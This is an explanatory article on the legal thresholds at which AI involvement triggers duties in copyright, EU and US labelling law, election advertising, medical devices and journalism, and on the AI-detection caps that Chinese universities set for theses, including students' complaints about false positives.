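# Legal thresholds for how much AI involvement triggers an obligation

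## What a threshold of AI involvement is

An involvement threshold is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) has played a large enough part in a work or a decision to trigger a duty. Past that point, the person or company responsible may have to label the work, declare the use of AI, submit a product to a regulator, or go without a right they would otherwise have had. Rules in copyright, academic integrity, election advertising, medical device regulation and journalism all contain such thresholds, but set them at different levels.

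Suppose a woman types a page of notes about a town council's plan to close a library, and a chatbot turns them into an 800-word article. She rewrites the opening, cuts two paragraphs, corrects a date and publishes it under her name. The facts and the angle are hers. The chatbot wrote most of the sentences, but she read them all and could have changed any of them. At what point should a rule treat the article as AI-made? Few people would call it that if the chatbot had only fixed her commas, and few would object to the description if she had published the chatbot's draft unread.

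The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) traces the question of machine involvement to 1965, when Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, asked whether a person was basically the author of a computer-assisted work, with the machine only "an assisting instrument", or whether the machine itself had conceived and carried out the expression. His colleague Barbara Ringer added that the Office could not refuse to register a work merely because someone had used a computer to make it. Machines can now supply more of the expression than they could then.

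### What generative AI contributes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It uses a model, which consists of computer code and a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on existing material. The user types a prompt describing what they want, and the model produces something that fits both the prompt and the patterns in its training material. A language model builds its answer a small piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can yield different drafts. The U.S. Copyright Office points out that the output may also omit things the user specified and include things they didn't.

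Nothing in an ordinary sentence records whether a person or a model wrote it. Once the woman in the example has rewritten parts of the draft, even she may not be able to tell her words from the model's unless she kept the earlier versions. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that no method can identify AI-made content with certainty. Some developers put a watermark, a hidden signal, into their systems' output, but compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a text can remove it, and a very short answer has no room for one.

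### Why rules need a threshold

The simplest rule would apply the duty to any use of AI, and many legislators have proposed this. Fábrega and colleagues analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the European Union, dating from January 2022 to January 2025, seven of which had been enacted. Seventeen covered content that AI had generated or modified in any way, often with a phrase such as "in whole or in part". Read literally, that wording covers an email corrected by a spelling checker, since spelling and grammar checkers often use AI. It also covers many phone photographs, because camera software routinely uses AI to adjust things like brightness, sometimes without the owner knowing. A labelling duty this broad would put labels on most of what people read, so the labels would tell them very little. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) cites industry analyses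 that found some AI-generated content in up to 74% of newly published web pages.

A duty that covers only fully automatic output is too narrow, because a publisher could escape it by changing one sentence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, prevent this by treating material that mixes human and AI work as synthetic. Under the guidelines, if one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a human checks only the grammar, that check does not count as human review. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, warns of labelling that covers too much or too little, and lists some intermediate cases, such as beauty filters, automatic captions, an extended background and a swapped face.

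Some researchers would rather describe AI involvement than ask a yes-or-no question about it. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* proposes a voluntary graded scale. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) suggests that writers describe their use of AI by four factors: how replaceable the AI was, how much effort they themselves put in, how intentional the use was, and how much of the output went directly into the text. Effort mattered little to the readers and writers in that study. Copyright law also disregards it, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Feist* that labour alone earns no protection. Either scheme would describe the library article better than a single label could, but a regulator who wants to impose a duty must still set a threshold by naming the step on the scale where the duty begins.

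### Five kinds of test

A share test sets the threshold by how much of the output AI produced. Wisconsin's election law, for example, covers content "substantially produced in whole or in part" with AI. Eight of the 43 texts that Fábrega and colleagues examined rely on a word like "substantially", which the drafters did not always define. The share also depends on what one counts. In the library article, the model wrote most of the sentences but may have contributed none of the facts.

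Under a function test, the obligation depends on what the AI did. Under the AI Act, a system that corrects grammar performs "standard editing", and its output needs no mark, but a summary of the same text does. The number of words changed is not decisive, since the European Commission groups translation with grammar correction even though translation replaces every word. A participant in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI disclosure on social media, regarded using AI to remove an object from a picture as routine editing, because people can get a similar result by hand in Photoshop. For the Commission, the answer depends on how the removal affects the picture. Cleaning off dust spots is standard editing, but taking out a person in a way that changes the meaning is not.

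Copyright law uses a control test, which depends on whether a human determined the expressive content of the result. In the U.S. Copyright Office's view, someone who only types prompts into an image generator is not the author of the picture, because prompts alone give too little control over its expression. Someone who creatively modifies or arranges the output can claim copyright in that contribution.

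Under a review test, the duty does not apply if a responsible human has examined the output. An EU publisher need not label an AI-written article on a matter of public interest if an editor has checked its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption does not depend on how much of the article AI wrote. American medical device law contains a looser version. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, software that advises health professionals can fall outside device regulation only if, among other conditions, its purpose includes enabling them to review the basis for its recommendations independently. Because this condition concerns the software's purpose, it does not require a particular doctor to carry out the review.

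Under an effect test, the obligation depends on what the audience would be led to believe. California's AB 2355, on political advertising, covers AI-generated content that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". An effect test and a share test can give opposite results. In the AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real things and falsely appears authentic. The European Commission gives the example of an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which is not a deepfake even though AI made all of it. A real photograph with one swapped face could be a deepfake.

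A pure effect test would not mention AI. The EU's Digital Services Act comes close, because the measures it lists for very large platforms cover misleading images regardless of the tool that produced them. Fábrega and colleagues point out that an effect test based on false appearance misses obviously fake content, which can still do serious harm, as pornographic deepfakes do.

Legislators often combine these tests. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) pairs a share test, "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", with a control test that exempts content eligible for copyright registration from labeling. The AI Act applies a function test to machine-readable marking, an effect test to deepfakes and a review test to published text.

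### The threshold, the duty and who bears it

A threshold determines whether a duty arises. Legislators decide separately what the duty is and who owes it. Of the texts Fábrega and colleagues studied, 26 placed a duty to disclose on users of AI tools and 14 on the companies that provide the models.

The AI Act places duties on both providers and deployers. The provider, the party that supplies an AI system, must make its output detectable by machine. The deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, must label deepfakes and some published text in a way that people can perceive without special tools. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark alone. Someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, and neither is a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency.

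| Field | What crossing the threshold brings | Who bears it | What the rule rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (US) | No protection for the AI-made parts; a declaration on registration | The person claiming copyright | Statute as courts interpret it; for the declaration, agency guidance issued in 2023 |
| Academic integrity | A declaration, or a misconduct case over undeclared or forbidden use | The student or researcher | University regulations, journal policies and contracts |
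| Election advertising | A disclaimer | The campaign or advertiser | State statutes, enacted in California and Wisconsin among others |
| Medical devices (US) | Regulation as a device, which can include review before sale | The manufacturer | Federal statute, in force; non-binding agency guidance of January 2026 |
| Journalism | A label | The publisher | Professional codes and newsroom policies; in the EU, the AI Act, whose labelling duties apply from 2 August 2026 |

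New York's news bill would add a state statute to the last row. The legislature passed it and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. She had not signed it by late July, when the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) appeared.

The legal basis of a definition affects how much weight it carries. A statute binds everyone within its reach. Agency guidance records how officials read the statute, but a court may read it differently. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A contract binds those who accepted it, so its definitions can vary from one organisation to the next, as they do in social media companies' terms of service. *Governance of AI-Generated Content*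 (2026) identified 14 platforms with rules on disclosing AI involvement, and where those rules depend on "significant" involvement, each platform decides what counts as significant. According to a count cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly define AI-generated content or a related concept.

The duties also differ in weight, and a heavier duty needs a more exact threshold. A publisher may lose some of its readers' trust by adding a needless label. A writer can lose the exclusive right to sell a work because of a mistake about authorship. With medical software, a mistake either delays a useful tool or lets an unsafe one reach patients without review.

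### Measurement, enforcement and stability

Each of these rules raises three questions: can anyone measure how much AI was involved, can anyone enforce the duty, and will the threshold stay in the same place as models improve?

Thresholds are hardest to apply when they depend on how someone made the work. To apply a share test to the library article, an outsider would need the notes, the chatbot's draft and the final version, and would have to choose a unit to count. A review test requires evidence of what an editor did. For an effect test, the assessor can examine the finished item, though people may disagree about what an audience would believe.

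Enforcement depends partly on whether an authority can measure AI involvement, because otherwise it has to rely on honest declarations. It also depends on how many people or companies the duty covers. A duty on model providers applies to relatively few companies, while a duty on users can apply to anyone with a chatbot, which Fábrega and colleagues warn makes violations harder to track.

A rule that is clear and enforceable today can still shift as the technology changes. Critics of New York's bill have asked how it would keep pace with AI, the Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports. The U.S. Copyright Office explicitly bases its conclusion about prompts on how "current generally available technology" works, and has said it will keep watching for developments that might warrant revisiting that conclusion. If a later system followed its user's instructions closely enough, the same control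 test could make that user an author without any change to the statute.

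## Copyright: human authorship and the duty to declare AI material

United States copyright law has two thresholds for AI involvement. The first determines which parts of a work, if any, the law protects. The test is whether a human determined the expressive elements, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds rather than the idea behind them. The second applies to anyone who registers a work with the U.S. Copyright Office. Applicants must declare and disclaim any AI-generated material unless the amount is de minimis, or too small to matter in law. A novelist who lets a chatbot write one chapter keeps the copyright in the others, but must declare that chapter when she registers the book.

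The authorship requirement comes from the Copyright Act, a statute in force. The duty to declare AI material comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), a statement of agency policy that took effect on 16 March 2023. Copyright arises without registration, as soon as someone writes down or records an original work. But registration lets American owners enforce their rights in court, and the Office receives roughly half a million applications a year. Few of those works come before a judge, so in practice the Office's view usually prevails. That view isn't final, however. The National Law Review points out that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on the powers of agencies, only courts can settle what an ambiguous statute means.

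### How courts define an author

The Copyright Act protects "works of authorship" without defining an author. Courts first had to decide whether a work made with a machine had an author in the nineteenth century. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a company accused of copying a photograph argued that the picture had no author because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had composed the scene that the camera recorded. He had posed his subject, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

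Disputes over commissioned work show how much control a person needs to be the author of something that someone else makes. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a nonprofit organisation conceived a sculpture and hired an artist to make it. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author, and an appeals court in the same dispute regarded the organisation's detailed suggestions as unprotectable ideas. In *Andrien* (1991), by contrast, the plaintiff had told a printer exactly how to rescale and reletter a collection of maps, and the court treated him as the author because the printer had only transcribed what he wanted. A person can therefore be the author of something that someone else makes, as long as the maker makes no expressive choices. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether a user is more like the plaintiff in *Andrien* or the organisation in *Reid*.

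No American court has accepted a non-human author. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled against a monkey that had taken photographs of itself. In an earlier case about a book supposedly dictated by spiritual beings, the same court protected the human selection and arrangement of the messages but not the messages themselves. The Copyright Office now treats AI-generated material in much the same way.

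Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the first American case about AI output. In 2018 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and stated that an algorithm had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, noting that by his own account Thaler had played no role in using the AI to generate the picture. In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It relied on provisions that make sense only for people, such as those that base the length of copyright on the author's life and pass rights to a surviving spouse. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026).

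In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the D.C. Circuit did not decide how much human contribution is enough for copyright, because Thaler had disclaimed any. It also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, a requirement that would limit what Congress could change. Late in the case, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this because he hadn't made the argument to the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal is not a ruling on any of these points.

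### What the Copyright Office accepts as human control

Most works fall between Thaler's picture and one that a person made unaided. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed these works in its January 2025 report, a non-binding interpretation of the statute that draws on more than 10,000 public comments.

Assistive uses of AI do not affect copyright. For example, film studios use AI to make actors look younger or remove a crowd from a shot, and musicians use it to identify chord progressions. A writer may also ask a chatbot for an outline and write her own text from it, because none of the output ends up in the book. In its comments, the company Scenario asked for a presumption based on the type of platform, under which output from systems that handle several media would normally be protected. The Copyright Office instead looks at how a person used the system, because the same software can sharpen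 a drawing or produce all of it.

Prompts caused most of the disagreement. The Office starts from the rule that copyright protects expression, not ideas. In its view, a prompt conveys an idea, and the AI system determines how that idea is expressed. To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of requests about lighting, focus and setting. The picture included the spectacles and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the prompt had requested. The system supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, which the prompt had not specified, and added an incongruous human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

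According to the Copyright Office, revising a prompt many times does not make the user an author, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again and copyright does not reward effort. The Office says that picking the best result does not make the user an author either. Some commenters compared a user who keeps prompting until the output matches her intention to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared the user instead to someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one that fits, which does not make that person its author.

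Other copyright scholars, including Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person should count as the author if her prompts are specific enough for the output to reflect her original conception. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, considers the Office's conclusion about prompts too broad. Several commenters pointed out that copyright tolerates a good deal of chance. Jackson Pollock could not foresee where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running does not choose when an animal walks past. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the placement of each addition, and that the photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. It said that the test is the degree of human control, not whether the outcome was predictable.

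That answer weakens one part of the Office's case. If Pollock can be the author of an unpredictable splash of paint, the fact that one prompt yields two different cats proves little about authorship. Some systems already let users fix a starting number, called a seed, and get nearly the same picture each time, but this makes the result repeatable without deciding anything more about how it looks. The gaps in the prompt are better evidence, because someone who never mentioned the breed or the pose did not determine them. A longer prompt would leave fewer gaps, so this evidence supports the Office's conclusion for most pictures people generate today more firmly than it supports a general rule about prompts.

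The Office's finding covers only current technology. It wrote that "There may come a time" when prompts give enough control, and an AI system's contribution would then be as mechanical as that of the printer in *Andrien*. The Office also thought that technical progress might reduce users' control, because some systems rewrite or expand a prompt before acting on it and so make decisions that the user might have made. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily give its user more control, which matters for how any control test applies to later systems.

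Users can contribute expression more directly by giving the system something they made. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with rose stems growing from it, fed the drawing into an image generator and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems in the output clearly come from the drawing. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, in March 2023, but the registration covers only the human drawing that remains perceptible in it, not the realistic lips, the lighting or the shadows. Later that year, the Office's Review Board refused to register *Suryast*, for which the applicant had instructed an AI system to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to his own photograph. The Board found that the output did not clearly show the photograph. A similar principle would apply if an author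 uploaded a story and had the system convert it from the first person to the third.

People can also modify or arrange AI output and claim copyright in their creative changes or arrangement, but never in the underlying material. An arrangement of only two or three elements generally does not qualify. A film with AI-generated special effects is copyrightable as a whole, even if the effects alone are not. Cases are harder when software regenerates a chosen region of a picture, or a highlighted passage of a document, in response to a new prompt. The Office accepts that such tools can let a user control which elements appear and where, and decides case by case whether the result is original enough.

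### When an applicant must declare AI material

An applicant can have a valid claim to authorship and still have to declare AI-generated material. In the U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 webinar for applicants, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, Robert Kasunic, who directs registration policy, said that applicants should consider the AI-generated material on its own and ask whether it would be copyrightable if a human had made it. If so, the applicant must declare it; otherwise it is de minimis and need not be declared.

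The test thus applies the same standard of creativity to the machine's contribution that copyright applies to people's work. That standard is very low. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court said that even a slight amount of creativity will suffice, so a small amount of AI-generated material can trigger the duty. A member of the webinar audience asked exactly what proportion of AI material is more than de minimis. Kasunic replied that the Office could give no number of words, pixels or notes, because the question concerns quality as well as quantity. The hypothetical examples that he and his deputy, Erik Bertin, worked through are more informative.

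| Work | What AI did | Must the applicant declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Young adult novel | Suggested names, plot points and dialogue, none of which the author put into the final draft | No |
| Children's textbook | Checked spelling and grammar, numbered pages, generated a table of contents and formatted the text | No |
| Reality television episode | Blurred faces and license plates | No |
| Period film | Removed mud from a costume, repeating an edit that a human had made in one frame | No |
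| Rhyming children's book | Supplied two lines of verse on six or seven occasions | Yes |
| Novel in letters and emails | Wrote the messages of an AI character, some of which the author revised | Yes, for the text the author left unrevised |
| Film remake | Recreated the New York skyline and produced some special effects | Yes |

In the rhyming book, a dozen or so lines of AI-written verse are enough to trigger the duty to declare, even though the author wrote the rest and drew all the pictures. AI translation counts only as standard editing under the EU's AI Act, but it has heavier consequences in copyright. The Copyright Office would probably refuse to register an AI-made English translation of a Japanese memoir, because it sees no human authorship in the translation. The author should register her Japanese text instead. She could then sue anyone who copied the English version, because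 copying it would also infringe the original.

To declare AI material, an applicant fills in one box with a phrase such as "some text generated by AI" and another with a description of the human contribution. The applicant doesn't have to identify the AI-generated sentences or remove them from the submitted copy. This keeps the process simple, but describing the AI material only as "some text" leaves a court to work out later which text the owner can sue over. Kasunic said that a declaration only occasionally leads to a refusal.

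Under the U.S. Copyright Office's policy, an applicant who omits the declaration and fails to correct the record risks losing the benefits of registration, because the Office may cancel it. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court in an infringement case may also disregard a registration if the applicant knew that the information was inaccurate and accurate information would have led the Office to refuse registration. The Supreme Court held in *Unicolors* that an applicant who makes an honest mistake of fact or law does not have that knowledge. Kasunic warned that wilful blindness to the disclosure requirement would not count as an honest mistake, though he thought a court unlikely to blame someone who registered before the March 2023 policy. Even a registration that survives such a challenge gives the owner no basis for suing over the AI-generated parts.

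### Three registration decisions

Kashtanova, who later made *Rose Enigma*, registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as its author without mentioning AI. The Copyright Office accepted the application as submitted, then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI Generated Images* reports that the Office considered the application incorrect, or at least substantively incomplete. In February 2023 the Office cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures but not the individual images.

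Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a fine art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen told a Copyright Office examiner that he had entered revisions and prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times to reach the first version of the image, according to IP Update's *Tragic Ending* (2023). He then removed flaws and added new visual content in Photoshop, and enlarged the picture with another AI program. The Office asked him to disclaim what Midjourney had generated. He refused, so the Office denied the whole application, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office denies Jason Allen was author of Theatre D'opera image* (2023) explains. Its Review Board confirmed the refusal in September 2023. If Allen had limited his claim to his Photoshop changes, the Office could have considered whether those were creative enough to register.

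*A Single Piece of American Cheese* took far less work. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of Invoke, which sells an AI image platform, made it. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes the process. Keirsey entered a prompt asking for fractured glass with faces in its facets and noodles for hair, and picked one of three resulting images. He enlarged it and then used inpainting, in which the user selects a region of a picture and has the AI regenerate only that region. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, adding a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and a melting slice of cheese. The Office rejected Invoke's application in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of the editing, and argued that the picture resembled a collage. On 30 January 2025 the Office registered the human "selection, arrangement, and coordination" of the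 AI-generated material.

Keirsey succeeded and Allen did not partly because their claims covered different things. Allen wanted protection for the whole image, including everything Midjourney had drawn, while Invoke asked for protection of the way Keirsey had put the parts together. The two men also used their software differently. Each of Allen's prompts produced another complete picture for him to accept or reject, while Keirsey decided which part of an existing picture would change and where the new element would go. *Zarya* fits the same pattern, since Kashtanova had chosen the images and laid out the pages. Neither effort nor the number of prompts can explain the different outcomes for Keirsey and Allen.

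Invoke could also prove what Keirsey had done, because its software keeps provenance metadata, a record attached to the file of how it was made and with which tools, and stores each regenerated region as a separate layer. Patry thinks this record changed the Office's mind, since the alterations seemed slight to him, and he doubts that many artists will have such tools or the legal help that Invoke had. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, also notes how little the final picture differs from the first output, and infers that the threshold for arrangement is not high. Invoke said afterwards that it had been looking for this "floor" and had not intended to make a masterpiece.

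Edward Lee, a law professor, welcomed the registration but called the Office's distinction false. He argues in *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) that inpainting is also prompting. A user who marks a region and types "melting cheese" has no more control over how the cheese looks than someone who types the same words to generate a whole picture. Lee would ask only whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means.

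His description of inpainting is accurate, but the Office can accept it and still keep its distinction, because it registered the position of the cheese among the other elements, not the drawing of the cheese. An ordinary prompt usually leaves the position to the system as well. The distinction weakens when a prompt specifies the layout in detail and the system follows it. The Office's reasoning gives no obvious ground for treating that user worse than one who marks regions with a mouse.

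Keirsey's approach secures only a thin right. Under the Office's reasoning, Invoke could object if someone reproduced the whole composition, but not if someone cut out the slice of cheese and used it elsewhere. Winshel observes that nobody will know how much such a registration is worth until an owner sues for infringement and a court separates the arrangement from the images in it.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

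Allen challenged the refusal in a federal court in Colorado in September 2024, suing Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. His case raises the question that *Thaler* left open, because nobody disputes that a human directed the software. On 25 August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and Lee filed a brief supporting him the following week, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*.

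Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his use of Midjourney to a photographer's use of a camera. He also rejects the Copyright Office's comparison to rolling dice. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* summarises his position that the prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. If that is right, he met the requirement in *Sarony* by using a machine to give visible form to his own conception. The Office replied in January 2026 that he is trying to claim authorship of expression that Midjourney created.

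The camera analogy is strongest on trial and error. Photographers who take hundreds of shots and keep one are still its authors, even when they were lucky. A judge who accepted the Office's remarks about dice without qualification would have trouble explaining why. But the photographer in *Sarony* owed his copyright to arranging the scene before the shutter opened, and the camera then recorded it by a fixed optical process. Allen described a scene, and Midjourney supplied the figures, the folds of their clothes and the light falling on them. His 624 attempts may show that he knew what he wanted, but they do not show that he determined those details. To show that, he would need to connect particular features of the final image to particular instructions, roughly as Keirsey did using Invoke's layers.

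Allen's refusal to disclaim anything makes the dispute unusually clear. If he wins, prompts alone can make someone an author in at least some cases, contrary to the Office's report. If he loses, people who edit or arrange AI output can still register those contributions. A change in who counts as an author would also affect New York's bill on AI-generated news, because of the bill's copyright exemption. The last filings Law360 lists are from January 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled as of December 2026.

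### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese courts also require a human author but have been more willing to find one. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that a man had made with Stable Diffusion, as the U.S. Copyright Office recounts in its 2025 report. The court held that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected personal intellectual choices. The Copyright Office would treat the same conduct as repeated prompting and refuse protection. The Beijing decision does not bind other Chinese courts. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, denied protection to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, whose creator could not produce adequate records of how she had made them. A claimant who relies on prompting to show control therefore needs to have kept the prompts.

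The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author", and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. Protection lasts 50 years from the making of the work. Parliament passed the provision decades before generative AI, and the UK Intellectual Property Office found no court decision applying it to AI in a 2022 review. The law does not specify whether the person who makes the "arrangements" for a chatbot's article is the user who types the prompt or the company that built the model. The government decided in 2022 to keep the provision, then included computer-generated works in a new consultation in December 2024. The provision was still law in January 2025, when the U.S. Copyright Office published its report.

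## Academic integrity: limits on AI use by students and researchers

Academic integrity rules require students and researchers to be honest about whose work they submit. A student writes a thesis to show what she can do, so text from a chatbot may break the rules even if it is accurate and she has checked every line. The penalty can also be heavier than in copyright, because a university can refuse the whole degree, while an author who used AI loses protection only for the AI-made parts of a book.

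Most of these thresholds come from university regulations, school handbooks, journal policies and grant conditions. China also has a degree law that treats ghostwriting a thesis as misconduct for which the student can lose the degree (Wang Jiarui, *Technical Scrutiny and Jurisprudential Reflections on AIGC Detection*, 2026). Chinese universities generally treat an AI-written thesis as ghostwritten, and many have tried to express the permitted amount of AI writing as a percentage.

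### Percentage caps on theses in China

In May 2024, Tianjin University of Science and Technology adopted a cap on AI-generated text in undergraduate theses. According to China Daily, the university warns students whose thesis appears to be 40% or more AI-generated and requires them to correct it. Sixth Tone later counted at least 15 universities that had announced such checks within one year, with limits ranging from under 20% to 40%. Hu and Zhang's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* (2026) draws on interviews with dozens of students from the class of 2026 and reports the same range for undergraduates, with stricter limits for many postgraduates.

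The number that counts against the cap, which students call the "AI rate", comes from an AI-text detector, which estimates from the text alone how much of it AI wrote. Many universities use the detectors of CNKI and VIP, two Chinese platforms that also check for plagiarism. Unlike a plagiarism checker, an AI-text detector has no copied passage to show the student, as Wang Feng, dean of communication at East China Normal University, points out in Xinhua's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026). Students therefore have to work out what caused their score.

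The table gives limits for students graduating in 2026 or 2027, and for postgraduates at Lanzhou. The sources are Huanqiu's *Graduation Theses Will Be Tested for Their AIGC Rate*, Lin's *Will an Excessive AI Score Block a Thesis Defence?* (2026), and notices from Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics (2025) and Beijing Normal University (2026).

| University | Limit on the AI rate | What happens above the limit | Source |
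|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan University | 20% in the humanities; 15% in science, engineering and medicine | The thesis cannot go to review or defence | Huanqiu |
| Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics | 15% for doctorates, 20% for full-time and 25% for part-time master's degrees | The student revises and takes a second test; after a second failure the degree rules apply | Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics |
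| Jimei University, finance school | Below 30% | The student must pass once before the defence and again before the school archives the thesis | Lin |
| Zhejiang University of Science and Technology | Below 40% | No defence until the student passes a retest or wins an objection | Lin |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 40% | Experts assess the thesis and question the student | Huanqiu |
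| Shandong University of Finance and Economics | 40%, as a reference | The student revises but need not take another test | Lin |
| Beijing Normal University | None | The score serves only as a reference | Beijing Normal University |

A thesis with an AI-detection score of 18% would pass in Sichuan University's history department but fail in its engineering school. Zhengzhou University has a general limit of 40%, but some of its colleges set theirs at 10%, according to Huxiu's *This Year's Graduates Are Busy Separating Their Theses from AI* (2026).

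The universities give different reasons for their limits. Lanzhou sets its lowest limit for doctorates because they should show independent and creative research, and allows part-time master's students more because of their circumstances. In Nanjing, Li Xin, a deputy head of academic affairs, told Chinese state television that the university had considered the accuracy of current detectors when it chose 40%. The limit therefore includes a margin for error, and does not mean that the university thinks students may have a chatbot write 40% of a thesis.

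A percentage also depends on what the university counts. In July 2024 the journalism school at Beijing Normal University and the communication school at East China Normal University told students to mark AI-generated content in red and keep it below 20% of an assignment. Wang Feng has since explained that the limit applied only to AI-generated text that students left unchanged. The U.S. Copyright Office made a similar distinction when it did not require the author of the novel in letters to declare the AI-written messages she had revised. Students can apply Wang's definition to their own work if they have kept the chatbot's draft, but a detector can't apply it because it analyzes only the final version.

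### How students respond to the score

VIP rated the thesis of Ge Jiayi, a final-year student, as 56% AI-generated. She told Chinese state television that she had used AI to find and add some theoretical material, but that the abstract, the project plan and the core of the work were her own. VIP rated the project plan, including its timetable, as 97% AI-generated. She then asked a chatbot to make the thesis less tightly logical and somewhat more colloquial, and the score fell to zero. By her account, AI had a larger part in the version that passed than in the one that failed, so a different percentage threshold would not have solved the problem.

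Other students rewrite by hand. Wu Junwei, who studies artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University of Science and Technology, said that VIP gave a thesis he had written himself a score of 60%, and he spent several days changing the wording to bring the score below 10%. A postgraduate in central China told Hu and Zhang about paying 780 yuan (about US$110) for repeated tests. Some students removed technical terms and broke up paragraphs, which made their theses harder to read. A law graduate said that supervisors now rarely suggest substantial changes to a final draft, because even a small edit could push the score over the limit.

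Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. Xinhua reports a score above 80% for a classic essay by Zhu Ziqing, who died in 1948, while Hu and Zhang got a score of zero for an article written entirely by the chatbot DeepSeek. Scores can also change over time, according to the title of Qilu Yidian's *The Same Passage, Unchanged, Showed AI Features When Retested Five Days Later* (2026). This matters most when a university tests old work. TMTPost's *This Year's Graduates, Stuck on the AI Rate* describes a woman whose thesis scored 47% in a spot check a year after she received her degree. A university counsellor warned her that her degree might be at risk, and she had to explain where her material had come from and which sentences were hers.

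The caps are easy to administer and deter students, according to Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, who nevertheless thinks the thresholds lack strong scientific support. Bi (2026) adds in *Theses Need an "AI Defence Line"* that a university may face legal consequences if it awards degrees for AI-written theses, and that a common standard can reduce unfair differences between examiners. Most of the students Hu and Zhang interviewed did not oppose testing outright, because they knew classmates who relied too much on AI. The caps may also hold back fewer students than the complaints suggest. Hu Zhijun, a deputy head of academic affairs at Zhejiang University of Science and Technology, said in June 2026 that no student there had graduated late because of the test.

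Fairness between examiners is a weaker argument if the detectors disagree. Wu said different systems gave his thesis quite different results. His university lets a student who disputes a score submit another report that does not rate the thesis as high-risk, and a panel in the student's college decides whether to accept it.

### Partial retreat from the caps

Some Chinese universities now test every thesis for AI-generated text but do not treat the score as decisive. Beijing Normal University's March 2026 notice calls the result a probabilistic estimate with technical limitations and bars examiners from using it to judge originality, but keeps a 15% limit on copied text. Shandong is also stricter about copied text. A student whose thesis reaches an AI rate of 40% revises it and moves on, but a student whose thesis still has more than 30% copied text on a second check fails.

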